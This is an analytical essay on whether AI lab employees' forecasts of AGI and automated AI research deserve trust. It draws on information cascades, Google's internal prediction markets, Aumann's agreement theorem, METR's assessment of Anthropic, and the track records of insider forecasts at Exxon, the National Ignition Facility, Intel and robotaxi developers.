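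Bikhchandani and colleagues point out that when a group punishes dissent, conformity gets stronger as more people conform, whereas a cascade is no stronger after a thousand people than after three. How people react to bad news is therefore a clue to why they agree. For example, two months after the press reported that OpenAI's Orion model had disappointed staff, Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis still sounded confident about AGI. A pure cascade should have been easier to disrupt. Their confidence may have come from private results with reasoning models, but social pressure or commercial interest would also explain it, and the views of two executives don't show what the rest of their labs believed.

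### Bets inside Google

Google's internal prediction markets let researchers track in unusual detail how opinions spread inside a technology company. The markets opened in April 2005, and employees used artificial money to bet on questions such as how many users Gmail would have or whether a project would finish on time. A bet paid one unit if the event happened, so its price could serve as a probability. In *Using Prediction Markets to Track Information Flows*, Cowgill, Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2008) analysed the trades of 1,463 employees up to September 2007. They matched the anonymised trades with office locations, project records and a survey of who knew whom.

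The prices were reasonably accurate overall, but employees overpriced outcomes that were good for Google by about 10 percentage points on average. In markets with two possible outcomes, they paid an average of 46 for the good one and earned back only about 20. Employees were more optimistic on days when Google's shares rose and on the following day.

A run of bad luck at Google seems unlikely to explain the over-optimism. The company's share price more than tripled over the period, and most of the rise came in 2005, when the bets were most over-optimistic.

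Google employees were too optimistic only about things they controlled, such as finishing projects and opening offices, and not about demand for Google's products or outside events. If lab staff are similar, their forecasts of when they will finish their own automated researcher deserve more suspicion than their forecasts of what competitors will do.

New employees were the most optimistic, which fits the idea that people join companies they have high hopes for. Those with longer tenure and more trading experience were better calibrated, and the bias shrank over the two and a half years. These markets settled every quarter, so people soon found out when they had been wrong, whereas a lab employee who joined in 2020 expecting AGI in 2035 has not yet had that feedback.

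Employees' bets also resembled those of the people sitting near them. If a colleague ten feet away had bet on an outcome, an employee was 12–20% more likely to take the same side. The resemblance faded with distance across a floor, and bets made on different floors of one building were no more alike than bets made in different cities. "Only 100 feet away, it's like a different city," Eric Zitzewitz told The Dartmouth (2008). Friendship made little difference, though professional ties had some effect.

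Sitting near each other probably caused Google employees to bet alike. Cowgill and colleagues could test whether Google had instead seated like-minded people together, because its American staff changed offices about every 90 days. An employee's bets resembled those of current neighbours and of neighbours from three months earlier, but hardly resembled those of people who would become neighbours three months later.

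We can't tell from the trades whether neighbours exchanged evidence or copied each other. Cowgill and colleagues also caution that many of the questions had little to do with employees' main work, so people may have formed their opinions mostly through small talk. AI timelines are closer to the main work of a frontier lab, so staff may think about them more carefully. Still, a pollster who wants independent opinions from a lab should sample people from different floors.

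In *Corporate Prediction Markets*, Cowgill and Zitzewitz (2013) counted traders in Google's markets as insiders if they worked on the project in question or were friends with someone who did. These insiders made 10% of the trades and leaned towards optimism, but did not systematically make or lose money. Long-serving software engineers at headquarters, who were well connected within the company but usually not close to the project, were less optimistic than other traders and made more money. For a lab, this suggests asking experienced staff about a neighbouring team's project rather than their own.

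The markets could also bring out doubts that staff might not raise in a meeting. Google had failed for six straight quarters to hire an executive for a new project, and bettors had predicted this. A senior executive joked to the staff, "I am shocked and outraged by the lack of brown-nosing at this company." Google filled the post the next quarter.

### Votes and secrecy at AI labs

Hao (2020), in *The Messy, Secretive Reality behind OpenAI’s Bid to Save the World*, reported that OpenAI employees voted every year on when AGI would arrive. Half the lab thought it was likely within 15 years, or by about 2035, and employees' estimates differed widely. A cascade would not produce such a wide spread. But employees mostly saw the vote as a fun way to bond, so some may not have thought hard about their answers.

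Other parts of Hao's account describe conditions in which social pressure could grow. A passage reproduced in Slashdot's *The Messy, Secretive Reality Behind OpenAI's Bid To Save the World* (2020) describes a company obsessed with secrecy, its image and the loyalty of its employees. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s flagging techno-utopianianism exposes tensions between business and public benefits* (2020) reports that Hao spent three days at the office and found a mismatch between what OpenAI professed and how it worked in private. It also describes the company's charter as having taken on a "quasi-religious quality". None of this proves that anyone changed a forecast to fit in, and a visit in 2020 is weak evidence about the much larger company of 2026.

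Secrecy inside a company can make cascades more likely. When a lab restricts a project to a small team, everyone else has to judge it by indirect signs. An engineer on another team might notice that the project has been getting more chips and that its members seem excited, without ever seeing a result. Like the employees in the model, he knows what others chose but not why. If twenty people have seen the result and 980 have inferred from their behaviour that it must be good, a poll of the lab will seem to show a thousand independent opinions, though only twenty are based on the result itself.

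Compartments can also protect a lab from shared mistakes. Two teams that never talk can't copy each other, so if they reach the same conclusion from different experiments, their agreement is stronger evidence. They lose this protection if both take their view of the future from the same executive. Secrecy also makes it harder to correct shared mistakes with tools such as prediction markets. Google's internal prediction markets covered more than 60% of its main quarterly goals, but it had to leave out some projects because too few people could know about them.

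### The employees' letter

On 28 July 2026, lab employees published "Pacing the Frontier", their largest joint statement about the pace of AI. By the end of the day, 1,134 people from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta had signed it, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. The signers, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked the American government to support international work on tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They wrote that the leading AI companies believe they "could be close to automating AI research".

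Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described a growing consensus among the people building AI that they may soon need to slow down. The Decoder wrote that the signers did not agree with each other and were asking for the ability to brake, not for a pause. Both descriptions can be right, because people with very different timelines can sign the same short text. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, described the requested tools as a way to slow AI development if that is ever needed. Someone who sees a 10% chance of automated AI research by 2028 might want them almost as much as someone who sees a 90% chance.

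A signature is therefore weak evidence about dates. If 90% of the signers would have signed if automation were close, and 70% if it were not, each signature has a likelihood ratio of about 1.3. The signatures are also not independent, because an employee who sees that the chief executive has signed may infer that the worry is justified, or just that signing is safe. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by thezvi, reports that by the next day the letter had 1,224 signers and both OpenAI and Anthropic had endorsed it. Some of the signers' reasons were already public. Axios linked the momentum for a slowdown to a summer of unsettling leaps in AI capabilities, many of which outsiders who followed the news had also seen.

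The list of names contains some clues about pressure. *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) includes a copy of the first day's list, with 867 named signers and 267 anonymous ones. The anonymous signers, almost a quarter of the total, could not have been signing publicly to impress colleagues. Some may have feared that signing would harm them, which suggests that there was pressure against signing at their companies. Only 70 signers left a public comment. A comment that gives a reason is more useful than another name because readers can judge the reason. The list also doesn't show how many employees read the letter and decided not to sign.

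### Argument and daily experiment

A defender of the labs could reply that researchers, unlike the employees in the cascade model, show each other their data. Someone who claims that a new training method will work at scale has to produce the scaling curve, and a sceptical colleague can test the claim within days. Outsiders may wait months for a paper and then argue about figures they can't check. Labs might therefore correct their mistakes much faster than outsiders do.

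The model supports this reply. Bikhchandani and colleagues find that when people can see the evidence behind earlier choices as well as the choices, a long enough run of contrary evidence will reverse a mistake. Experimental results that the whole lab can read work like the public releases that raised the share of correct cascades from 81% to 98%. Corporate prediction markets also suggest that a company's staff can forecast well collectively. Cowgill and Zitzewitz found that markets at Google, Ford and Koch Industries forecast better than the companies' own experts, with squared errors up to 25% smaller.

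The reply works better for disputes that experiments can settle, such as one about next month's training run, where a researcher who is wrong will soon know. When colleagues disagree about AGI in 2032, no experiment can settle it, so they have to compare judgements, and the most respected person's view may prevail. Argument also doesn't remove an error that everyone shares. If a lab's internal benchmarks consist mainly of tasks with easily checked answers, its staff could debate them openly and still overestimate progress on everything else. Outsiders who study how companies use AI might notice this error sooner, despite knowing far less about the models.

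A lab could easily reduce the problem by collecting forecasts before people discuss them. Bikhchandani and colleagues note that a group may do better if its first members choose without seeing each other's choices, because each choice then reveals that person's own evidence. OpenAI could run its old vote this way by having employees submit dates and reasons privately before hearing from senior colleagues. Adding questions that settle every quarter would let the lab measure r. Holding the vote both before and after staff read an important internal result would also show how far the result itself had moved their forecasts.

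## Disagreement among insiders who see the same data

Suppose a lab privately asked its employees when AI will automate AI research, and their answers ranged from 2028 to 2045. A sceptic could argue that the lab's data can't settle the question, because if it did, the people who had seen it would give roughly the same date.

The argument from disagreement works only if the employees have seen the same data and are answering the same question. Even then, it does not show that the data is worthless. Two doctors can look at the same scan, both become more worried about the patient, and still disagree about the diagnosis.

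### Aumann's agreement theorem

A theorem that Robert Aumann proved in 1976 seems to strengthen the sceptic's case. As Aaronson summarises it in *The Complexity of Agreement*, honest, rational people who start from the same prior can't "agree to disagree" once their opinions are common knowledge. A prior is the probability a person gives to a claim before seeing any evidence of their own. The theorem holds even if the people have seen different evidence and never share it.

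Common knowledge means that each person knows the other's opinion, knows that the other knows theirs, and so on. An example in *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022), adapted here to a lab, shows why knowing each other's opinions is not enough. The world is in one of four equally likely states, and AI automates AI research by 2028 in states 1 and 4. The true state is 1, but Ada can tell from her evidence only whether the state is one of the first two or one of the last two, and Ben can tell from his only whether it is state 4.

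Ada has narrowed the possibilities to states 1 and 2, so she gives automation a 50% chance. Ben still considers states 1, 2 and 3 possible, so he gives it 33%. Each can work out the other's number. But Ben can't be sure that Ada knows his, because if the true state were 3, she wouldn't know whether his was 33% or 100%.

If they share their estimates, they soon agree. Ben says 33%, which publicly rules out state 4. If the state were 3, Ada would now drop to 0%. She repeats 50%, so Ben rules out state 3 and moves to 50% as well.

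Two people can also agree without having learned what they could from each other. Suppose a new training method works only if two teams' experiments give the same result, and each team knows only its own result. Both teams put the chance that the method works at 50%, and neither learns anything from hearing the other's estimate. If they compared results, they would know whether it works.

Aaronson showed that two people who meet Aumann's assumptions need to exchange on the order of 1/ε² bits to get within ε of each other with high probability, however much each of them knows. That is roughly 100 bits to get within ten percentage points and 400 to get within five. Colleagues exchange far more than this in a conversation over lunch. If they still disagree about timelines after years of talking, at least one of Aumann's assumptions probably fails.

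The common prior is the least realistic assumption. Employees arrive with different views on how often rapid progress in a field runs into an obstacle, or on whether skill at programming carries over to choosing research projects. Common knowledge fails when a lab restricts a project to a few people, or when engineers keep their real estimates to themselves. *Tractable Agreement Protocols* (2024) points out that earlier theorems also require people, at every step, to take account of everything they have seen. The paper does without these assumptions, but its guarantees apply to a long series of questions. A lab could use that approach for weekly predictions about experiments, but not for predicting the arrival of AGI, which will happen at most once.

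### When a shared result leaves the gap unchanged

Two hypothetical employees differ only in their priors. One thinks there is a 20% chance that AI research will be automated by 2028, and the other thinks there is a 50% chance. Both then see the same series of independent internal results, each four times as likely if AI research will be automated by 2028 as if it won't.

| Results seen | First employee | Second employee | Gap |
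|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 50% | 30 points |
| One | 50% | 80% | 30 points |
| Two | 80% | 94% | 14 points |
| Three | 94% | 98% | 4 points |

The first result raises both probabilities by 30 points, so the gap between them doesn't change. A pollster who asked only afterwards would find the same gap and might wrongly conclude that the insiders had learned nothing from the result.

The gap does limit how strong their evidence can be. If these two are still 30 points apart, their combined evidence has a likelihood ratio of at most 4. With a ratio of 64, as in the last row, they would almost agree.

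This calculation assumes that they interpret each result in the same way. If both started at 25% but one thought a result had a likelihood ratio of 4 and the other thought 1.5, they would end at 57% and 33%. METR's analysis of Anthropic's benchmark scores allows this kind of dispute. Brinsa reports that METR's estimate of the acceleration ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how it assumed task difficulty was distributed, and that most of these assumptions fitted the data about equally well. When explanations fit the data equally well, people fall back on their priors to choose between them.

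### Disagreement within one company

Anthropic's staff did not agree on how much of the company's speed-up came from AI. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they now try far more. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. Both could accept that progress had doubled in speed and still expect different rates of progress next year. A better model could cause another doubling if AI caused the first, but Anthropic would have to keep adding researchers if the cause was hiring.

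They may also have been generalising from their own teams, in which case they had not seen the same data. METR had data from across the company and attributed most of the current speed-up to AI. But it wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain how to combine it. Uncertainty is different from disagreement, since two people can share the same wide range of estimates.

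Anthropic's February survey comes closer to a controlled comparison because 16 employees answered the same question about the same model. Five initially gave higher answers than the other 11, perhaps partly because they interpreted the question differently. Anthropic then followed up only with those five, which made agreement more likely. In its May review, METR (2026) recommended a larger sample and finer answer options, which would also show more clearly how much employees disagree.

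In the same review, METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, but did not accept Anthropic's argument for that conclusion.

In August the reverse happened, and a small difference looked larger than it was. Anthropic reported a private estimate of just under 2 as not yet a doubling, while METR thought the models had plausibly crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Cut-offs tend to exaggerate disagreement. Suppose two analysts estimate the speed-up at 1.9 and 2.1, each with a standard error of 0.4. They give a 40% and a 60% chance that it exceeds 2, but if they have to answer yes or no, they will give opposite answers.

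Employees' reports about their own productivity are harder to compare. In the survey of heavy users of Claude Opus 4.5, the median reported gain was 2x and the mean was above 3x, so the upper half must have averaged more than 4x. They all used the same model but had different jobs, so their gains may really have differed that much. A forum post by wunan quotes Hjalmar Wijk, who suspected in November 2025 that the figures were inflated. He also thought Anthropic had given very little evidence to rule out a dramatic acceleration soon.

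People can disagree about even a single public number. Kwa's colleagues at METR could dispute what he inferred from Anthropic's merged code without seeing any internal data.

Lab staff even differ in how much inside information has changed their minds, as Buck's acquaintances did about misalignment. Those who barely changed their views may have seen less, or may have correctly guessed what they would see. Readers of METR's report on Anthropic differed in a similar way. It surprised some of them but not the blogger Zvi (thezvi), because he had started with different expectations.

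### Rival labs and former employees

Disagreement between labs supports the sceptic much less, because employees of different labs have seen different data. OpenAI had its reasoning research for at least ten months before it released o1, and Buck has heard that the company wrongly assumed its competitors knew about the method. An OpenAI researcher arguing about timelines with a friend at Anthropic in early 2024 might not have realised that the friend was missing an important fact, and their disagreement would have been a sign that private data mattered.

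Gossip narrows these gaps. Buck writes that some companies are good at tracking rumours about their competitors, and that he often hears about one company from friends at another.

It is hard to tell whether the labs' leaders disagree, because their forecasts are for different milestones. In January 2025, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind expected AGI in three to five years, or 2028–2030. A year later, Dario Amodei of Anthropic expected AI to be better than humans at essentially everything within a few years, provided that the exponential trend continued. OpenAI gives March 2028 as its date for an AI researcher that can "further progress on deep learning and alignment", as quoted by The Indian Express. All three could be right if an AI researcher arrived in 2028 and AI that is better than humans at essentially everything followed in 2030.

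Former employees are freer to speak than current staff, but their information goes out of date. If Buck's estimate of a 2.5-month advantage is roughly right, someone who left a year ago knows little that a well-connected outsider doesn't. They could disagree with current staff because the staff have newer data, because of whatever made them leave, or because of a new employer's interests.

Ilya Sutskever said in November 2024 that the results of scaling up pretraining had plateaued, and two months later Sam Altman expressed confidence about AGI. The two remarks are compatible, because Sutskever was talking about one stage of training and Altman about the whole route to AGI.

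Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who has since left, changed his mind about coding agents after using tools that anyone could buy. In October 2025 he called the enthusiasm for coding agents exaggerated. By late January 2026 he was describing a sudden change in how he worked, having handed most of his programming over to agents in December.

### Disputes about words

Some disagreements would disappear if people defined their terms. In September, Amodei described recursive self-improvement as "AI's growing ability to build the next generation of AI", according to a November 2026 Associated Press report. It has already begun at Anthropic by that definition, but not by the Indian Express's stricter one, which allows no human intervention. METR understood that AI could not yet, by itself, contribute very significantly to the most important parts of model training.

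Anthropic's researchers also told METR about "signs of life", meaning early indications that AI could soon make such contributions. Two employees who agreed on every definition could still disagree about whether "soon" means six months or three years, and that disagreement, unlike the one about the term, would affect their timelines.

To find out how much of the disagreement comes from definitions, a lab could ask its staff when they expect specific events, such as the first model that Anthropic trains without a human choosing any of the experiments. If those dates were much closer together than the same people's AGI dates, differing definitions of AGI would explain much of the spread in the AGI dates.

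### Whether insiders moved together in 2026

Checking whether people moved in the same direction when new internal results arrived is more informative than measuring the spread of their views, because a shared shift can leave that spread unchanged. Most members of METR's team came to believe in an acceleration they had not expected, though they still disagreed with each other.

The disagreement may have persisted because the team had to judge how much weight to give conflicting evidence. Some growth rates had recently risen further, which suggested that METR's estimate was too low, but the benchmarks' focus on checkable tasks suggested that it was too high.

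In a post that ETV Bharat reproduces, Sam McCandlish of Anthropic wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He and METR's researchers have different employers and incentives, so their agreement is more informative than agreement between two Anthropic executives would be. But two of his colleagues helped METR interpret the data, and he doesn't say what he believed before the newest models arrived.

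Anthropic's staff probably moved in the same direction too, because their average self-reported productivity gain doubled in a few months. But their individual answers may have spread further apart even as the average rose, and the answers were about productivity rather than dates.

Hassabis's public forecast barely changed. In June 2026 he still thought AGI was a few years away, which again means 2028–2030 if "a few" is two to four. He may have seen nothing at Google DeepMind that changed his mind, or his wording may be too vague to show a change of a year.

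Insiders agreed more visibly on policy, with the July letter and the support for Amodei's call in September for a slowdown, but neither is much evidence about AI timelines. The agreement on policy was also limited. Mills reported in Axios that staff at Anthropic and OpenAI were still arguing in November about whether to train new frontier models at all.

A lab could test whether insiders' forecast dates converge by holding private polls before and after the day a new model becomes available to most employees. Brinsa describes that day as one of the most useful dates in METR's assessment. The polls would show whether the spread of forecasts had narrowed and how far the average had moved.

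For now, METR's experience is the best evidence of what happens when several people study the same internal data. Most of them changed their views in the same direction, which would be unlikely if the data were uninformative. But the data were not decisive, because they still disagree about how fast Anthropic had progressed in the past year, which is an easier question than when AI will automate AI research. An outsider can therefore reasonably move in the same direction, but should be wary of adopting one insider's confidence, since an employee may be 80% sure of automation by 2028 while a colleague who has seen the same results is only 50% sure.

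## How insiders' forecasts fared in earlier technologies

Nobody can check a lab employee's AGI forecast yet. But developers of earlier technologies also based forecasts on data the public lacked, and enough time has passed to compare those forecasts with what happened.

| Developer | Private data | Forecast | How far ahead | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exxon | Its own climate models | Warming of about 0.20 °C per decade | Up to 42 years | Mostly accurate |
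| National Ignition Facility | Simulations built on lower-energy experiments | Fusion ignition by September 2012 | 3 years | Ignition in December 2022 |
| Intel | Defect rates in its factories | Mass production of 10-nanometre chips in 2016, later in 2017, then in late 2018 | About 15 months for the last of these dates | Mass production in 2019 |
| GM Cruise | Test drives | Robotaxis in large cities in 2019 | 2 years | A small paid service in 2022, abandoned in 2024 |
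| Waymo | Test drives | Self-driving cars for ordinary people by 2017 | 5 years | Public driverless rides from 2020, in 14 cities by 2026 |

### Exxon's climate projections

Exxon's scientists reported 16 projections of global temperature between 1977 and 2003, some in internal memos and others in scientific journals. Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes, in *Assessing ExxonMobil’s global warming projections* (2023), compared them with the warming that followed, in most cases up to 2019. They counted a projection as accurate if it differed from the observed trend by no more than the margin of error. Ten of the 16 (63%) were accurate. Several of the 16 are high- and low-emission versions of the same projection, and counting each graph or table once gives ten out of 12 (83%).

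Wide error bars make this test easier to pass, so Supran and colleagues also calculated a skill score, which compares a projection's error with the error of a forecast of no warming. If the world warms by 0.18 °C a decade, a projection of 0.20 °C is off by 0.02 and a forecast of no warming is off by 0.18. The projection's error is 89% smaller, so it scores 89%. Exxon's projections averaged 67%, and those from models its scientists built or ran themselves averaged 72%. One 1982 projection, in an internal briefing, scored 82% over 37 years, though it narrowly failed the error-bar test.

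However, an outsider who read the scientific journals could have forecast the climate as well as Exxon's scientists did. Academic and government projections from roughly the same period gave a similar rate of warming and were about as accurate as Exxon's. Academic co-authors had also helped develop the models behind 11 of the 12 projections that Exxon produced itself.

Outsiders did not know what Exxon believed. Its chief executive, Lee Raymond, wrote in 2000 that scientists did not understand climate change well enough "to make reasonable predictions", although Exxon's scientists had been making such predictions for two decades. If the public had read the company's internal memos, they would have learned a lot about Exxon's candour but little about the climate.

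### Fusion ignition by 2012

The National Ignition Facility (NIF) in California fires a laser into a small metal cylinder. The cylinder gives off X-rays, which crush a capsule of hydrogen fuel until its atoms fuse. Ignition occurs when fusion releases more energy than it took to start the reaction. A three-year campaign was meant to reach ignition by the end of September 2012.

Scientists had built computer models over many years of experiments at lower energies. According to Laser Focus World's *Will NIF number nuclear fusion among its accomplishments?*, the models predicted that laser pulses of 1.8 megajoules should ignite the fuel. The laser performed better than specified, but the fuel did not ignite.

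NIF tracked its progress with a number that would equal 1 for a target releasing one megajoule of fusion energy. Ten months before the deadline, the number was 0.1, but Physics Today's *NIF ignition milestone remains elusive with 10 months to go* reported that it had risen fivefold since June. At that pace, it would have reached 1 in about eight months, shortly before the deadline. Instead, Crandall's (2012) *External Review of the National Ignition Campaign* reported to the US Department of Energy that the number was still 0.1 at the end of the following May.

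One obstacle appeared only as NIF got closer to ignition conditions. Scientists aimed to crush the capsule at 370 kilometres per second, but above 300, material from its shell mixed with the fuel and sharply reduced the output. In the models, this mixing began only at higher speeds. The models also overestimated how efficiently the laser's energy would reach the capsule. Even after scientists adjusted the simulations for known faults, the best shots produced only 20% of the predicted energy.

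A government official named Deeney told Physics Today, in *NIF to shift emphasis after the facility’s failure to achieve ignition*, that the schedule was "predicated on the ICF codes being a good guide". The ICF codes are the simulations of this kind of fusion. A neutral physicist who trusted them would also have expected ignition, so dishonesty isn't needed to explain the mistake.

Outside reviewers who saw the results in May 2012 called fusion ignition that year "highly unlikely", and they were right. But they had more experimental data than the people who had set the deadline years earlier. Several of the reviewers also expected ignition within a few years, but it took ten years.

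Official opinion then became much more pessimistic. The American Institute of Physics quotes a May 2016 government report as saying that the question was if NIF could reach ignition in its current configuration, "and not when". Physics Today's *NIF quest hobbled from the start* adds that, according to the same report, no known design would guarantee ignition. NIF achieved ignition six and a half years later. A forecaster who had concluded from the missed deadline that the approach would never work would have been more wrong than the original optimists.

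### Intel's 10-nanometre chips

Intel's problem was making chips cheaply in large numbers. Its 10-nanometre process printed very fine patterns by splitting them into several exposures, a method called multipatterning. Tom's Hardware's *Intel's 10nm Is Broken, Delayed Until 2019* reports that this caused too many defects, so the yield, the share of chips that work, was too low.

Small errors in estimating each step can ruin a forecast of the yield. Suppose a chip has ten layers that each need four exposures, and each exposure leaves 99% of the chips intact. The yield is then 0.99^40, or 67%. If each exposure leaves only 98% intact, the yield is 45%.

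Intel's first 10-nanometre processors were originally due in 2016 (Engadget, *Intel delays Cannon Lake chips again*, 2018). The date later slipped to 2017 and then to late 2018 (Computing, *'Yield issues' delays Intel's shift to 10nm*), and in April 2018 the company moved mass production to 2019. Its chief executive, Brian Krzanich, said yields were improving more slowly than expected. Its finance chief admitted that Intel had "bit off a little too much" (HEXUS, 2018).

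Intel missed a date about 15 months away even though it had data on its yields that its rivals lacked. Its April 2018 forecast of 2019 was better. By then, Intel said it understood the defects and had planned improvements. A year later, Tom's Hardware's *Intel Qualifying 10nm Ice Lake CPUs* (2019) reported that the company was about to approve its first high-volume 10-nanometre product and had raised its production goals for the year. But this forecast was easier to get right because it covered a whole year.

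### Robotaxis

In November 2017, General Motors told investors that its subsidiary Cruise would launch robotaxis in large cities in 2019. Cruise knew better than any outsider how its test cars behaved, but it did not begin charging for driverless rides in San Francisco until June 2022. California suspended its driverless permits in October 2023, after a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian. GM stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

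In September 2012, Google co-founder Sergey Brin said that ordinary people would be able to use self-driving cars within five years. Google's self-driving car project, which became Waymo, opened fully driverless rides to the public in October 2020, about three years later than Brin predicted and only in the Phoenix area.

Waymo's service has since become much larger. In September 2026 it was opening to the public in Denver, San Diego and Tampa, which brought it to 14 cities (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). Regulatory data show about 357,000 rides a week in California that month, the most so far, though nearly half the miles Waymo's cars drive there are without a passenger (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*). Waymo's developers were right that the technology would work but wrong about when.

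Test drives can mislead developers about how much work is left, because rare problems take a long time to appear. Suppose a car has to handle 100 kinds of unusual situation, each of which comes up once per million miles on average. After two million miles of testing, about 14 of them (100 × e^(−2)) will not have come up. Developers who have fixed every problem in their records may still not know what the next one will be.

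### Company managers and outside analysts

Five famous cases are weak evidence for a general conclusion, but researchers have also compared insiders' and outsiders' forecasts across many companies. *Do Managers Always Know Better?* (Hutton, Lee and Shu, 2012) compared managers' forecasts of annual earnings per share with those of outside stock analysts. Managers did better when earnings depended on management decisions that outsiders find hard to anticipate, for example when the company had excess capacity, unusually large inventories or a loss. Analysts did better when earnings depended on economy-wide factors such as GDP and energy costs. Neither group was better at forecasting the effects of industry trends.

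For AI, this suggests trusting a lab more on the size of its next training run than on the electricity supply in 2030, though the division isn't always that clear. *When Micro Firms Speak Macro* cites work by Ali and colleagues (2021), who found that analysts tend to be more accurate in industries sensitive to external shocks. But CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Economic Downturns and the Informativeness of Management Earnings Forecasts* (2021) reports that managers became about 6.5% more accurate relative to analysts during a recession, which it attributes to managers being better able to judge how a downturn will affect their own company. A lab might likewise be bad at predicting a chip shortage but good at working out how one would affect its next model.

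Managers' forecasts look much worse over longer periods. *Managers' Forecasts of Long-Term Growth in Earnings*, a preliminary draft by Koo and Yeung, examines forecasts of earnings growth over the next three to five years that managers issued between 2001 and 2009. On average, managers forecast growth of 15% a year, but earnings grew by 3%. At those rates, a company earning $100 million would expect to earn $175 million four years later but would actually earn $113 million.

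Koo and Yeung found that managers' forecasts above the analysts' contained no useful new information on average. Those below did, though they were still too optimistic. Bayes' rule predicts this pattern when most insiders lean towards optimism whatever they see. But a later published paper, *The issuance and informativeness of management long-term earnings growth forecasts* (2018), found that both upward and downward guidance added information, especially where competition was high and investors monitored the company closely. It is therefore disputed whether outsiders can ignore insiders' good news.

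Outsiders also forecast poorly at long range. McKinsey's *Prophets and profits* found that from 1985 to 2000, forecasts of large American companies' earnings were 10% too high one year ahead, 18% at two years and 22% at three. *A re-examination of analysts' superiority over time-series forecasts of annual earnings* (Bradshaw et al., 2010) found that over longer periods, analysts' forecasts were less accurate than simply assuming no change. An insider's poor long-range record is therefore a reason to put wider error bars on their forecasts, but not by itself a reason to prefer an outsider's.

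Managers can be overconfident about the near term too. Transport Topics' *Company Earnings Guidance Is Wrong About 70% of the Time* describes a 2021 survey of 357 executives and other professionals at public companies. More than three-quarters thought their company's earnings were very likely to fall within the range it had given investors. Earnings do so only about 30% of the time. But *Do Well Managed Firms Make Better Forecasts?* surveyed 8,000 British firms and found that the better-managed ones predicted their own sales and GDP more accurately and were also more certain of their predictions.

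Studies of large construction projects support the same conclusion as the long-range earnings forecasts. *Underestimating Costs in Public Works Projects* (Flyvbjerg, Holm and Buhl, 2002) compared estimated and actual costs for 258 transport projects. Almost nine in ten cost more than estimated, and actual costs were 28% higher on average. Estimates had not improved over 70 years. Flyvbjerg and his colleagues argued that honest mistakes should have become rarer with experience, and that planners had probably misrepresented costs to get their projects approved.

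### Three explanations

How far ahead insiders forecast does not explain their accuracy well in the five cases. Exxon's projections held for decades, while Intel was wrong about the following year. Short climate projections can be harder to score than long ones, because natural swings in temperature hide the trend. One of Exxon's covered only 1997–2010, and its skill score, adjusted for greenhouse gas levels, could be anywhere from −43% to 80%. A longer forecast is less reliable mainly when the extra time lets more unexpected events affect the outcome, as with a company's earnings.

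It seems to matter more whether the main remaining obstacle had already appeared in the data:

| Forecast | Had the main obstacle appeared in the data? | Did the forecaster gain from optimism? | Was the forecast right? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exxon's warming projections | Nothing new had to work | No | Mostly |
| NIF, ignition by 2012 | No | Yes | No |
| Intel, late 2018 | Yes, but without a working fix | Yes, until it missed the date | No |
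| Intel, 2019 | Yes, with a known cause and planned fixes | Yes, until it missed the date | Yes |
| Cruise, 2019 | Probably only in part | Yes | No |
| Waymo, 2017 | Probably only in part | Yes | No |

NIF fits this explanation best, because its models went wrong in conditions that earlier experiments had not reached. Intel fits less well, because it had seen its defects well before September 2017 and still misjudged how quickly it could remove them. Insiders therefore need data on progress in fixing a fault as well as on the fault itself. A lab that knows its models fail at open-ended research can't predict from that alone when the problem will be solved, but it might be able to if several recent changes to training had each reduced the failures.

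Incentives could also explain most of the results in the table. Exxon was the only company that stood to lose from its own forecast, and its projections were the most accurate. But Exxon also didn't have to invent anything for its forecast to come true, so we can't tell which of the two explains its accuracy. Intel's incentives were mixed, since optimistic dates may have pleased investors at first, but each delay embarrassed the company publicly.

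The earnings forecasts give a better test. Koo and Yeung note that managers tend to forecast this year's earnings too low, which makes the forecasts easier to beat, but tend to forecast growth over several years too high. Ignorance of the future would make both kinds of forecast less accurate, but it wouldn't explain why they err in opposite directions. Incentives can explain this, because investors will check this year's forecast within months but may never check the long-term one. People are also generally more optimistic about distant events, which may contribute.

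A forecaster can be too optimistic even with nothing to gain from optimism. Koo and Yeung describe a model by Van den Steen in which managers choose the actions they think most likely to succeed. Suppose five methods each have a 50% chance of working, and a company estimates their chances as 30%, 40%, 50%, 60% and 70%. Its estimates are right on average, but it picks the method it rated at 70%, so it expects a 30% chance of failure when the real chance is 50%. A lab that bets on the research method it considers most promising faces the same problem.

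Private data helped most where the result depended on company decisions that outsiders could not see, and where people would soon check the forecast. Even then, knowing more about a project does not prevent bias. In Google's internal prediction markets, employees were over-optimistic specifically about outcomes the company controlled.

### How far AI resembles these cases

Forecasting a model's loss is somewhat like forecasting the climate, because in both cases researchers extend a smooth relationship they have already measured. A lab may have a larger advantage over outsiders than Exxon did, since climate scientists published their models and labs keep many of their scaling curves secret. But a new training method can change a lab's curve, while the physics of the atmosphere stays the same.

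NIF is a closer comparison for automated AI research. Its scientists also expected a larger version of something they had studied to cross an important threshold, and they had seen several months of rapid improvement. The labs have better evidence in one respect, because their models already do part of the research, whereas NIF relied on simulations for conditions it had never reached. Partial success is also more useful in AI. A system that automates half of the experiments can help improve the next system, while a fusion shot at a tenth of ignition conditions produces data but no useful energy.

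A lab can copy a trained model perfectly, so it avoids Intel's manufacturing problem. But the arithmetic of yields still applies to an AI agent that works through a 40-step task and can't correct its mistakes. Agents that notice and repair their errors would do better, so a lab needs to know how often its agents make errors and how often they recover from them.

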